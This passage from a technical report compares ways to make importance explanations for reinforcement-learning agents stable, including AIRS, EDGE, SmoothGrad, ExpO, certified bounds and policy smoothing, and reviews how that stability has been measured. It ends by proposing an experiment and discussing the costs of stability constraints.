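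Adding up the embeddings is more questionable. The embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same sum, so the weight network can't distinguish them even if only one comes from a step near a barrier. The sum can also enlarge differences. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where each step's embedding has 16 numbers, raising them all by 0.1 moves the embedding a distance of 0.4 but raises the sum by 1.6. As in AIRS, training can reduce the penalty by spreading the embeddings further apart, so that noise of a fixed size covers less of the space between episodes.

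### Sampled noise or a derivative at a point

For very small noise, sampling measures almost the same thing as a derivative. If a score has slope *s* and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the average squared change in the score is about *s*²*σ*². Larger noise also reaches points where the slope is different.

Suppose a score is 2 at a recorded episode and stays flat until a point 0.05 away in one direction, where it jumps to 8. The derivative at the recorded episode is 0, so a derivative penalty misses the jump. The next table shows the results of sampling with noise along that direction.

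| Standard deviation of the noise | Samples beyond the jump | Average change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Fewer than 1 in a million | Almost 0 |
| 0.025 | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1.85 |

A derivative can also overstate instability. The score 0.001 · sin(10,000*x*) has slopes of up to 10, so a derivative penalty would treat it as highly unstable, but the score never changes by more than 0.002. Sampled noise would show that these changes are negligible.

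Sampling works less well with many inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.03 in any particular direction. If the score changes sharply in just one direction, most samples will barely reveal it, so sampling doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case. Neither does a derivative penalty. Sampling takes less computation, however, because it needs only another pass through the network, while a derivative penalty needs double backpropagation.

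The most direct comparison comes from robot control. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trained policies on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms. A gradient penalty left one policy jittery when they added noise to its observations, and it didn't reliably smooth the others. A penalty on sampled neighbours made the policies smoother in all six cases. They attribute the gradient penalty's weaker results to the fact that a gradient describes only a tiny region. But they chose that penalty's weight on one task, so that training would run without problems, and scaled it the same way for the others, so a different weight might have worked better.

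### Averaging explanations over noisy copies

Noise can also steady an explanation after training. *SmoothGrad* (2017) does this for heat maps of the pixels that influence an image classifier. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the method adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the gradients. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10–20% of the range of pixel values.

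The slope of the function *x* + 9 · max(0, *x* − 1) from earlier in the report jumps from 1 to 10 at *x* = 1. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a slope of 5.46 at 0.999 and 5.54 at 1.001, a difference of 0.07 instead of 9. If an explanation always lies between *a* and *b*, its exact average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4 · (*b* − *a*)/*σ*. More noise lowers this bound, but it also mixes in the slopes of more distant inputs.

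A program can average only a finite number of copies. Near *x* = 1, about half have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 10. With 50 copies, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.9, far more than the 0.07 that separates the two exact averages. Averaging has improved input stability here but reduced seed stability. Reusing the same 50 noise values makes the result repeatable, but then the average jumps by 9/50 = 0.18 whenever a copy crosses the kink.

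Averaging doesn't correct faults in the underlying method. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad inherits that method's sensitivity to transformations of the input. One common score is the gradient times the input. If a model predicts 3*x*, an input of 2 gets a score of 6. If every input is instead stored with 100 added, and the model subtracts 300 to compensate, its predictions stay the same, but the score for this input becomes 3 · 102 = 306. Averaging over noisy copies gives 306 as well.

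Guo and colleagues used SmoothGrad as one of their baselines, applying it to a recurrent network that predicts an episode's result. In AIRS, a developer could average *θ* over noisy hidden vectors, which would avoid creating drives that no car could make. The developer would still have to choose a noise level for each trained encoder, because the scale of the hidden vectors varies between encoders.

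*SmoothGrad* also reports that adding noise during training makes the heat maps clearer, and that adding it both during training and when computing the maps makes them clearest.

### Training an ordinary model to be easier to explain

EDGE_x and AIRS build the scores into the explanation model. ExpO (explanation-based optimization), by Plumb and colleagues, instead works with an ordinary network and a separate explanation method such as LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear approximation to the model's outputs near the input. The main version of ExpO uses the penalty from the previous section, which grows when such an approximation fits badly at points sampled near a training example.

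This is weaker than requiring a small Lipschitz constant. The function 100*x* is steep, but a linear function fits it exactly, so its penalty is 0. Its explanation is also perfectly stable, since the slope is 100 everywhere. ExpO therefore allows a prediction to change quickly, as long as a linear explanation can describe the change.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets and on predicting deaths in hospital. Its main version often improved measures of explanation quality on new data by more than 50%, usually with no loss of accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, they compared it with the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. ExpO was considerably more accurate but slightly harder to explain. When they increased its penalty until the two were about equally accurate, ExpO was easier to explain.

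They also asked people to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation to guide them. The 54 participants whose results they kept needed an average of 8.00 changes with ExpO and 11.45 with a normally trained model, so the benefit extended beyond the measures that training had optimised. Some participants still preferred the normally trained model, perhaps because its erratic predictions could jump into the target range by luck.

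ExpO guarantees nothing about any particular input. An earlier version of the paper by Plumb and colleagues gives a statistical bound on the gap between the average quality of explanations for training examples and the expected quality for new ones, assuming the model doesn't vary too much within each neighbourhood. The bound still allows a few very unstable explanations. Plumb and colleagues also warn that ExpO doesn't protect explanations from deliberate attacks.

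For episodes, the developer would apply ExpO to a network that predicts the final reward, not to the agent. This would take a lot of computation. If each state contains 20 numbers, a 1,000-step drive has 20,000 inputs, and with fewer samples than that, the linear fit would match every sample exactly and leave no error to reduce. The version of ExpO that changes one input at a time takes less computation because it doesn't need that many samples. But its explanations would give a weight to each number in each state, so the developer would have to combine those weights into a score for each step.

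### Bounding every explanation within reach

Wicker and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for explanations based on gradients. Their method takes a trained network and a box around an input, such as all inputs whose numbers each differ from the original by at most 0.01. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. The method works forwards through the network to find a range for each unit's value, then backwards to find a range for each gradient.

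For the function *x* + 9 · max(0, *x* − 1) on the box from 0.95 to 1.05, the input to the ReLU lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The ReLU's slope may therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the gradient of the whole function lies between 1 and 10. On the box from 1.1 to 1.3, the ReLU always has slope 1, so the gradient is exactly 10, which proves that the explanation is the same throughout the box.

The bounds are always valid but often too wide. Wicker and colleagues use a formula for multiplying matrices that can be illustrated with single numbers. Suppose one number is between 2 and 4 and the other is between 1 and 3. The formula multiplies the midpoints, 3 × 2 = 6, then adds and subtracts 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. This gives a range from 0 to 12, although the product can't be less than 2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so a failed certificate may mean only that the bound is loose. The calculation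 is fast, however, taking about as long as four ordinary passes through the network.

Wicker and colleagues also add the widths of the gradient ranges to the training loss. A width of zero means the gradient is constant, so the network is linear throughout the box. In their tests on financial, digit and medical data, only networks trained this way got useful certificates.

The method can also allow the network's weights to vary, and on medical images it ruled out successful attacks that changed each weight by up to 2.5%. This doesn't guarantee stability across seeds, because retraining from a new random start usually changes the weights by much more.

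For AIRS, the calculation could be simpler because the scores are outputs of *θ* and need no backward pass. Suppose that, for all hidden vectors in a box, the score for steering round the barrier lies between 0.52 and 0.68, and every other score is below 0.40. Steering is then certain to remain the most important step. To extend this guarantee to recorded states, a developer would have to pass the ranges through the encoder, where they could grow at each of the 1,000 steps. The published method also assumes layers that multiply by weights, add constants and apply a function that never decreases. It would have to be extended for common recurrent networks, which multiply units by one another.

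Later methods combine guarantees with averaging over noise. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) certifies attributions averaged over uniform noise. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats each pixel's importance as a classification and certifies it separately using randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer.

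A developer could similarly ask whether a time step ranks among the 50 most important. If the answer is yes for 90% of the noisy copies, the standard formula guarantees that "yes" stays the majority answer unless the episode changes by more than 1.28*σ*. The program estimates the 90% from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. It also applies only to the majority answer, not to the original explanation.

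Long episodes need a lot of noise. For the two 1,000-step drives from earlier, which are 1.58 apart, *σ* would have to be about 1.23, roughly 25 times the difference of 0.05 at each step. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* makes a related criticism, that earlier certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. It proposes a weaker guarantee that works with any attribution method, and finds that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better.

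### Explainers for time series

An episode is a time series, so explanation methods for time series might work for agents too. TimeX, from 2023, trains a second model to keep samples that are similar in the original classifier's internal map similar in its own map of explanations. This encourages related samples to have related explanations, but it also copies the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier places two nearly identical episodes far apart, TimeX doesn't bring their explanations together.

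*TimeX++* (2024) trains its explainer to produce altered time series that keep the original label and resemble real data. That would be useful for drives, where random noise can produce impossible sequences. But its published tests used eight synthetic and real time-series datasets and an environmental science application, not reinforcement-learning agents. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends the tests to recurrent and convolutional classifiers. To adapt these methods, a developer could train a classifier to predict whether an episode succeeds and then explain that classifier.

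### Smoothing the agent's policy

All the methods so far leave the agent unchanged. Robotics researchers often modify it, because a policy that overreacts to small changes in its observations can make a robot shake.

An early method, CAPS, penalises differences during training between the actions at consecutive steps, and between the actions for a state and a randomly altered copy of it. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this makes policies too smooth to react quickly, and instead penalises changes in the difference between consecutive actions. For example, the action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at every step, so CAPS penalises consecutive actions equally in the two. The new method gives the steady rise no penalty and the zigzag a large one.

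Kobayashi's L2C2 method limits the smoothing to a region around each recorded state. The region's size in each dimension depends on how far the state moved in the next step. If a car moved two metres forwards while its speed changed by 0.1, the region extends two metres in position and 0.1 in speed. The policy can behave quite differently outside this region.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka later found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed the policy, for three reasons:

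- It was meant to penalise close neighbours more heavily, but measured closeness by the largest relative change in any one dimension. With 100 dimensions, that change averages 99% of its maximum, so nearly every neighbour counted as distant.
- Its measure of the difference between two policies levels off when they differ greatly, so training had little incentive to correct the worst cases.
- It averaged the penalty over all the samples, which hid extreme cases.

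Their new version replaces the average with a formula that emphasises large values. For the earlier example of 99 ratios of 1 and one of 101, it gives about 101 instead of 2. The same formula could help the noise penalty in EDGE_x, which also reduces many changes to a single number.

They also tested the new version on a four-legged robot. When they doubled its sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell over with the unsmoothed policy but stayed upright with the smoothed one.

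Other methods differ in what they smooth. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalises the gap between each action and the action predicted from the previous state. Chen and colleagues penalise the gradient of the value function, from which the policy learns, and add no smoothness term to the policy's own loss. *POISE* (2026) also smooths the value estimates, but with respect to changes in the action. Its review of the field lists networks designed to limit the policy's Lipschitz constant directly.

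A smoother policy could indirectly help stabilise explanations. If two cars start five centimetres apart, the policy may keep their actions similar and therefore their recorded states close together. But it does not stabilise the encoder or *θ*, and a collision could still make the two drives diverge.

Smoothing the policy also doesn't help explain an existing agent, because it produces a new one. A developer who wants to know why a car crashed would get an agent that might not have crashed. The developer would have to record new episodes and retrain the explanation model, and its scores would describe the new agent.

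The table compares the methods by what they constrain, what they guarantee and what they cost.

| Method | What it constrains | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | The weights, which are the same for every episode | Scores never change with the episode | Cannot follow events that happen at different times |
| EDGE_x | The average change in the weights under sampled noise | None | Covers only wins and losses, and the noise level needs choosing |
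| Averaging over noise | The explanation, after training | A Lipschitz limit for the exact average of a bounded explanation | Many passes through the network, and random variation between runs |
| ExpO | How far the model departs from a linear function near training examples | A statistical bound on average quality, under assumptions | Many samples for each example when there are many inputs |
| Interval bounds | The range of all gradients within a box of inputs | Certain for the whole box | Loose bounds in deep or recurrent networks, and special training to get useful ones |
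| Randomized smoothing | The majority answer over noisy copies | Holds within a calculated distance, with high confidence | Many noisy copies, and heavy noise for long episodes |
| Policy smoothing | The agent's actions or value estimates | Usually none, and never for the explanation | A different agent, which needs new recordings |

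## How stability has been measured, and what the experiments found

AIRS and EDGE both come with a stability test, but the tests measure different properties, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Yu and colleagues tested seed stability by retraining AIRS with different seeds and comparing the scores for the same episode. Guo and colleagues tested input stability by adding noise to an episode and comparing the scores that the same model gave before and after.

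### Retraining with ten seeds

Yu and colleagues ran each explanation method ten times with different seeds, which gives 45 pairs of runs. For each pair they computed the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. They averaged the distances and divided by the episode length *T*:

seed distance = average of ‖*v* − *v*′‖₁ / *T*

Here *v* and *v*′ are the results of two runs, and a lower value means a more stable method. In the invented table at the start of the report, retraining changed the five scores of episode A by 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.40 and 0. The total is 0.90, so the seed distance is 0.90/5 = 0.18.

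The experiments covered driving, blockchain mining, malware mutation, and two layouts of the network simulator, called the chain graph and the random graph. Among the methods that train a model, the most stable was a linear regression on the outputs of a recurrent network. This regression gives every episode the same scores. AIRS came next, slightly ahead of an attention model, which learns what share of the total weight to give each step. Integrated gradients and smooth gradient were the least stable, especially in driving and malware mutation, which have the longest episodes. Highlights and Trust take importance from the agent's value function and involve no randomness, so their distance is always 0.

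Yu and colleagues credit AIRS's small lead over attention to the stability penalty. Their experiment can't establish this, because AIRS also differs from the attention model in having separate networks for the score and the contribution. They don't report the relevant comparison, between AIRS with and without the penalty.

If many models predict the reward equally well, the penalty might still make training runs with different seeds slightly more alike by favouring some of those models. But the penalty was meant to give similar episodes similar scores, and the experiment doesn't test this because it never compares two similar episodes.

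The distance also depends on the size of the scores. Attention scores normally add up to 1, so two lists can differ by at most 2 in total, and the seed distance of an attention model can't exceed 0.002 in a 1,000-step drive. AIRS's scores have no fixed scale, so the distance is large if one training run produces scores ten times as large as another, even when both rank the steps identically, and tiny if all runs produce tiny scores, whatever the ranking. Yu and colleagues don't mention putting the methods on a common scale, so a slight lead for AIRS is hard to interpret.

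An average distance also doesn't show whether the most important step stayed the same, though that is their stated reason for wanting stability. The lists (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) are 0.02 apart but have different top steps. The lists (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) are 0.60 apart but have the same top step.

### Randomising the highest-scoring steps

In their fidelity test, Yu and colleagues divide the change in reward from randomising the selected steps by the change from randomising steps chosen at random:

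relative reward difference = |*R*(selected) − *R*(original)| / |*R*(random) − *R*(original)|

Suppose a drive earns 280 points. Randomising the selected steps lowers this to 180, and randomising steps chosen at random lowers it to 230. The ratio is 100/50 = 2, so the selected steps mattered twice as much as arbitrary ones. A ratio of 1 or less means the explanation was no better than chance. Because the ratio uses absolute values, a step also counts as important if randomising it raises the reward, as happened in the failed network episode described earlier.

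The researchers randomised one step in the mining and network settings, and a window covering 5% of the episode in driving and malware mutation. They used 500 episodes per setting and repeated the experiment ten times. AIRS had the highest ratio in all five settings, and its lead was clearest in driving and the chain graph.

In the random graph the lead was small:

| Method | Average change in reward | Relative to random steps |
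|---|---|---|
| AIRS | 1,539.05 | 1.066 |
| Highlights | 1,491.11 | 1.033 |
| Attention | 1,487.34 | 1.030 |
| Steps chosen at random | 1,443.98 | 1.000 |
| Trust | 1,421.42 | 0.984 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1,395.43 | 0.966 |
| Linear regression | 1,394.87 | 0.966 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,392.88 | 0.965 |
| Smooth gradient | 1,345.50 | 0.932 |

Linear regression was the most stable trained method, but the steps it selected here mattered less than steps chosen at random. This is probably because this layout varies between episodes, and scores shared across episodes can't reflect that variation.

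However, Highlights has no seed instability and came within about 3% of AIRS. It needs the agent's value function, which developers don't always release, and it took 799 seconds to explain 500 episodes, compared with 448 for training and running AIRS.

In this setting, the ratio is the change in reward divided by 1,443.98 for every method, so AIRS leads Highlights by the same 3% on both measures. Yu and colleagues argue that AIRS's advantage is marginal in the ratio but much clearer in the change in reward, which can't be right.

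Yu and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see what it contributes. One varied how many steps they randomised. When they randomised six of the 15 steps in mining, or 30% of the steps in driving, every method's ratio fell below 1. They suggest that a long stretch of random actions ends the episode early wherever it occurs. The measure is therefore informative only when the randomised stretch is short.

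The other ablation varied how many steps AIRS's correlation filter keeps. In mining, the ratio stayed high when the filter kept between a third and two thirds of the steps, and dropped below 1 when it kept almost none. Correlation alone is therefore a poor way to find the critical step. Both ablations measured fidelity, not stability, and neither varied the penalty weight *λ*.

The penalty does at least seem affordable. This table gives training times in seconds.

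| Setting | AIRS | Attention | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain mining | 126 | 158 | 106 |
| Network, chain graph | 174 | 186 | 156 |
| Network, random graph | 424 | 433 | 403 |
| Driving | 765 | 769 | 743 |
| Malware mutation | 200 | 204 | 196 |

AIRS trained faster than the attention model in every setting, and took 2% to 19% longer to train than linear regression. Explaining 500 episodes then took 18 to 26 seconds. Integrated gradients and smooth gradient took 160 to 280 seconds, because they compute many gradients for each explanation.

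### Adding noise to an episode

The supplement to *EDGE* defines stability as the change in the explanation divided by the size of the added noise:

input instability = average of ‖*E*(*X*) − *E*(*X* + *ε*)‖₂ / ‖*ε*‖₂

*E*(*X*) is the explanation of episode *X*, *ε* is random noise, and the bars now stand for Euclidean distance. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the largest range of the input features. Guo and colleagues averaged the ratio over ten noise samples. They added noise only to continuous values, because adding it to a discrete action, such as a button press, would make the action invalid.

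EDGE scored exactly 0 in all five games because its weights are shared. It would have scored 0 even if those weights had been random numbers.

In Pong, all the saliency methods, which derive importance from a trained network's gradients, also had a perfect stability score of 0. The network they explained had learned to predict a win for every game. Its accuracy was still 88.9%, presumably because the agent had won about that share of the test games. The perfect stability probably came from this failure to learn, because explanations of a network that always gives the same answer are unlikely to change when noise alters the episode.

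A score of 0 doesn't always have this cause. Rudder, a method that spreads the final reward over earlier steps, also scored 0 in Pong, although it predicted results with an average error of only 0.012. Guo and colleagues don't explain why it scored 0.

EDGE_x was less stable than EDGE, despite its noise penalty. Guo and colleagues publish the exact values only as bars in a chart. They say that a stronger penalty or more training episodes would improve its stability, but they report no experiment that tries either. (Their supplement does include a test that varies a parameter called *λ*, but this *λ* controls how strongly training pushes EDGE's weights towards zero, not how stable they are.)

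The extra flexibility didn't improve accuracy either:

| Game | Test games | EDGE | EDGE_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1,880 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2,000 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 2,000 | 99.7% | 98.9% |

In Kick-And-Defend, EDGE got about 6 games wrong and EDGE_x about 22. Guo and colleagues suspect that EDGE_x, the larger model, overfit by learning accidental details of the training games. When they tested the explanations on the agent, the steps EDGE_x identified were also slightly less important than those EDGE identified. So in these games, weights that adapt to the episode were less stable and brought no measured benefit. AIRS did better than linear regression, which suggests that adaptive weights can help in other settings, perhaps because barriers and network connections vary more from one episode to the next than the phases of these games do.

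The supplement also separates two kinds of fidelity. The first, which Guo and colleagues call explainability, is fidelity to the explanation model. They keep the 10, 20 or 30 highest-scoring steps, blank out the rest, and check the probability *p* that the model gives the true result. The measure is −log *p*, so a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and lower is better. Testing the second kind, fidelity to the agent, requires changing the agent's actions in the game. Some explanations did well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

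The noise measure can be used to compare methods within a game but not across games. An episode of You-Shall-Not-Pass has 79,400 numbers (200 steps of 397 each). If each number has a range of 1, the noise has a length of about 0.05 × √79,400 = 14.1. Cart Pole has only 800 continuous numbers per episode, so its noise has a length of about 1.4. If the scores change by 0.5 in both games, the measure is 0.035 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 0.35 in Cart Pole.

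### Searching for the worst case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their self-explaining networks with a worst-case search like the one described earlier for other explanation methods. For an input *x*, they looked for the largest value of

‖*θ*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖

over all inputs *x*′ within a chosen distance of *x*. For methods without concepts, they divide by the distance between the inputs themselves.

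Self-explaining networks were consistently much more stable than every other method tested, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For data in tables, the concepts are the inputs, so the denominator of the instability measure is the same for every method and the comparison is fair in that respect. For handwritten digits, however, the network learns its concepts, so it could lower its measured instability just by spreading them further apart.

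Another difference between the tests favoured the other methods. The researchers could use gradients to search for the worst case in their own self-explaining networks, but for the other methods they had to try inputs and observe the results, with 40 tries for LIME and 200 for the rest. A limited search is more likely to miss the worst case and make a method look more stable than it is. Even so, the self-explaining networks measured as more stable.

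Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also varied *λ*, which makes this the most relevant experiment for judging the penalty. They used a breast cancer dataset and COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in the United States and their predicted risk of reoffending. Choosing *λ* meant trading accuracy against stability, but they were surprised to find that the penalty often increased accuracy. They think the penalty also acts as a general restraint on the model, like methods that prevent overfitting.

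The pattern was similar for handwritten digits. The strongest penalty caused the small fall in accuracy mentioned earlier, raising the error rate from 0.89% to 1.3%, an increase of almost half. Milder penalties raised it less.

One COMPAS example shows why the right amount of stability depends on the user. The researchers compared the explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. With the penalty, the two explanations were more consistent. A defendant might find that reassuring. But an auditor checking for discrimination wants to know whether that one difference changes how the model weighs everything else, and a penalty on such changes could make the evidence harder to find. (If the penalty also changes the model's behaviour, there may be less discrimination to detect.)

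Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola checked whether the weights were faithful to the model by setting one weight at a time to zero, measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlating these drops with the weights. Applied to AIRS, the same test would expose steps that rank high but contribute nothing to the predicted reward.

These results are good evidence that self-explaining networks can have stable explanations. They don't directly apply to AIRS, which computes its weights from a recurrent encoder's output rather than from the input. The published tests also cover only classifiers and don't compare explanations across seeds.

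### Measures from 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of measures that keeps the different kinds of stability apart. Each one turns an average change in the explanation, the drift *Δ*, into a score between 0 and 1:

reliability = 1 / (1 + *Δ*)

ERI-S measures input stability, or how much an explanation drifts when small noise alters the input. ERI-M compares explanations from retrained models or from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. ERI-T compares explanations at neighbouring moments in a sequence. Two further measures cover duplicated features and shifts in the data.

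The invented scores from the start of the report drift by 0.90 both between episodes A and B and after retraining, so both kinds of reliability are 1/(1 + 0.90) = 0.53. Dividing all the scores by 10 would raise both to 0.92 without changing any ranking, so these measures also need scores on a common scale.

The experiments covered brain recordings, human movement, Norwegian electricity demand and images, but not reinforcement learning. On the brain recordings, integrated gradients had a drift of 0.997 when noise was added to the input and 0.682 between model checkpoints, while SHAP had 0.949 and 0.841. SHAP was therefore slightly steadier than integrated gradients when the input changed but less steady when the model changed, which supports measuring the two kinds of drift separately.

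However, some of the published numbers need checking. SHAP's reported drift between checkpoints on the movement data is −0.2885. Drift is an average of distances, so it can't be negative, and this value would give a reliability of 1.41, above the maximum of 1.

ERI-T, the measure for neighbouring moments, also produced a strange ranking, in which randomly generated explanations scored as steadier than those from SHAP and integrated gradients on all three datasets in the table. On the brain recordings, the random explanations had a drift of 0.0042, compared with 0.0121 for SHAP and 0.0236 for integrated gradients. At least as implemented there, ERI-T can't distinguish a steady explanation from noise.

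Even a correct version would be poorly suited to step scores. Episode A's scores rise from 0.20 to 0.60 as the car steers around the barrier, then fall to 0.10. Their ERI-T is 0.78, while five equal scores would get a perfect 1.

Sengupta and colleagues also checked whether the most stable explanations were useful. They trained a simple model on the features that each explanation method ranked highest, and measured how much of the target's variation it could predict. An explanation that never changed had a perfect ERI-T, but the model could predict none of the variation from its features. With the features from a common gradient method, which had an ERI-T of only 0.21, the model predicted 87% of the variation.

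Two other works from 2026 do concern reinforcement learning, but neither tests whether similar episodes get similar explanations. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) replace an agent's policy with a small set of readable rules. The rules are judged by how closely they reproduce the agent's actions, how much reward they earn relative to the agent, and how many parameters they contain. In nine control tasks, the researchers trained three agents with different seeds, extracted rules from each agent three times, and averaged the results.

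Such an average shows how well the rules perform, not whether they stay the same. The researchers already had the models for a seed test, since they could have compared the three sets extracted from each agent. (Rules from different agents may differ for good reason.)

They also found that rules with smaller errors in single actions didn't always earn more reward, because small errors can accumulate and lead to a different episode. A test on single actions is therefore not enough for a method that explains final rewards.

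Veronese and colleagues define two distances between sets of logical rules that could be used for such a comparison: a syntactic distance, which compares how the rules are written, and a semantic distance, which compares what they mean. They use both to follow an agent through training and to compare agents with each other. A researcher could measure seed stability by extracting rules twice from the same agent and calculating the distances between the two sets.

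They also observe that general frameworks for evaluating explanations mostly address feature scores in supervised learning, where the data don't depend on the model's earlier choices. One framework, LEAF, measures how similar a method's explanations are when it explains the same prediction repeatedly, which is close to seed stability. The *XRL-Bench* results on single actions are still the nearest published measurements for input stability in reinforcement learning.

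### A test that would isolate the penalty

The published experiments each cover part of what is needed to judge a stability penalty:

| Experiment | Similar inputs | Different seeds | Fidelity | Different penalty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS | No | Yes | To the agent | No |
| EDGE and EDGE_x | Yes | No | To the agent and the explanation model | No |
| Self-explaining networks | Yes | No | To the model | Yes |
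| Sengupta and colleagues | Yes | Checkpoints only | Usefulness of the top features | No |

A better experiment would train AIRS with several values of *λ* and measure input stability, seed stability and fidelity on the same episodes. For the driving agent, it could work as follows:

1. Record one set of training drives and use it for every model. Rescale the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so that *λ* has a comparable effect in other tasks.
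2. Train models with *λ* = 0, 0.000001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, using the same ten seeds for each value.
3. Record 500 new test drives. Repeat each one with the same road and obstacles, but start the car five centimetres further left.
4. Keep the pairs in which the two cars stay close throughout and earn almost the same reward, and report how many pairs this excludes.
5. Scale each drive's scores to add up to 1, then compute the three measures below.

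This requires 50 models. Training them would take less than 11 hours if each took 765 seconds, as each driving model did for Yu and colleagues. The replays for the fidelity test would take additional time.

To measure input stability, the researcher has each model score both drives in a pair and computes the L1 distance between the two lists of scores. The distance could be low because the model gives all drives nearly the same scores, so the researcher should divide it by the average distance between unrelated drives. Suppose similar drives are 0.10 apart and unrelated drives are 1.00 apart, so the ratio is 0.10. If a stronger penalty lowers these distances to 0.01 and 0.10, the scores are flatter but the ratio is still 0.10, so the model is no better at treating similar drives alike.

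The researcher should also report how often the highest-scoring 50-step window moves, because that is the change an analyst would notice. Choosing pairs by their recorded states rather than their hidden vectors keeps the pairs the same for every model.

For seed stability, the researcher compares the ten models trained with the same *λ* on the same drives, using the same two measures. The 45 pairs of models aren't independent, because each model appears in nine of them, so any estimate of uncertainty has to treat the ten seeds as the sample. Reusing the seeds for every *λ* helps because each model trained with the penalty then has a counterpart that started from the same weights but was trained without it.

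To measure fidelity, the researcher randomises the agent's actions in the highest-scoring window and calculates the relative reward difference. AIRS can select windows only from the half of the episode that its filter keeps, so the test needs a second comparison with random windows from that half. If randomising the actions in those windows changes the reward just as much, the measured fidelity comes from the filter rather than the scores.

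The combination of results would show what the penalty does:

| Result as *λ* rises from 0 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar drives get more similar scores, unrelated drives stay apart, and fidelity holds | The penalty works as intended |
| All drives get more similar scores, and fidelity falls towards 1 | The scores are becoming uniform |
| Retrained models agree more, but similar drives still get different scores | The penalty narrows the choice of model without preventing jumps |
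| The penalty term shrinks, but none of the three measures changes | The encoder is enlarging its hidden vectors, or *g* is close to 0 where the scores are steep |
| Nothing changes between 0 and 0.000001 | At that weight the penalty is too weak to explain AIRS's lead over attention |

The last row assumes the experiment also includes a run with unscaled rewards, because rescaling them changes the effect of *λ*. Repeating the whole test in blockchain mining, where episodes last 15 steps, would show whether the results depend on episode length.

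## What stability costs: missed turning points, lower fidelity and uninformative scores

A stability constraint is based on the assumption that similar drives should get similar scores. This can fail when one car narrowly clears a barrier and another, which started five centimetres further right, clips it. The drives are almost identical, but their final rewards differ by 21 points, and different steps may have determined those rewards. Keeping the two drives' importance scores close together can hide the step an analyst most needs to find.

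### Two drives on either side of a boundary

Suppose the car that clears the barrier could still correct its course at step 3, while steering round it, so that step decided its outcome. The other car was already too close by step 3 and could have missed the barrier only by turning at step 2. Its contact with the barrier is so light that it hardly changes the recorded states, and the hidden vectors of the two drives are 0.05 apart.

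In this invented example, the first two columns of numbers show how much each step really mattered. The last column shows how close the model can come to the correct scores for the second drive if *L* = 2 and it scores the first drive correctly.

| Step | Clears the barrier, correct scores | Clips the barrier, correct scores | Clips the barrier, closest scores allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pulls away | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
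| 2. Nears the barrier | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 3. Steers round it | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 4. Returns to its lane | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5. Reaches the destination | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two correct lists are 0.78 apart, so a model needs an *L* of at least 0.78/0.05 = 15.6 to produce both. With *L* = 2, the lists must be less than 0.1 apart. By the margin rule given earlier, any lead above 0.141 then guarantees the same top step in both drives. Step 3 leads by 0.50 in the first drive, so it stays on top in the second, and the second explanation is wrong.

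Training could also produce a compromise. If it shifts both lists by the same amount, steps 2 and 3 score 0.39 and 0.41 in the drive that clears the barrier, and 0.46 and 0.34 in the other. The right step then ranks first in both drives, but its lead is only 0.02 in the drive that clears the barrier, and retraining with another seed could easily reverse that order.

The error in the predicted rewards wouldn't reveal the problem, because both predictions can be right even if one of the explanations is wrong. At a step with a score of 0.6, a change of 35 in the output of *g* accounts for all 21 points.

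Other cars are affected too. With *L* = 2, scores can change by 0.78 only between hidden vectors that are at least 0.39 apart. If five centimetres on the road always correspond to a distance of 0.05 between hidden vectors, the scores must be wrong for some cars within a band of starting positions 39 centimetres wide. Raising *L* to 15.6 narrows the band to five centimetres. No finite *L* removes it, because two cars can start arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the boundary.

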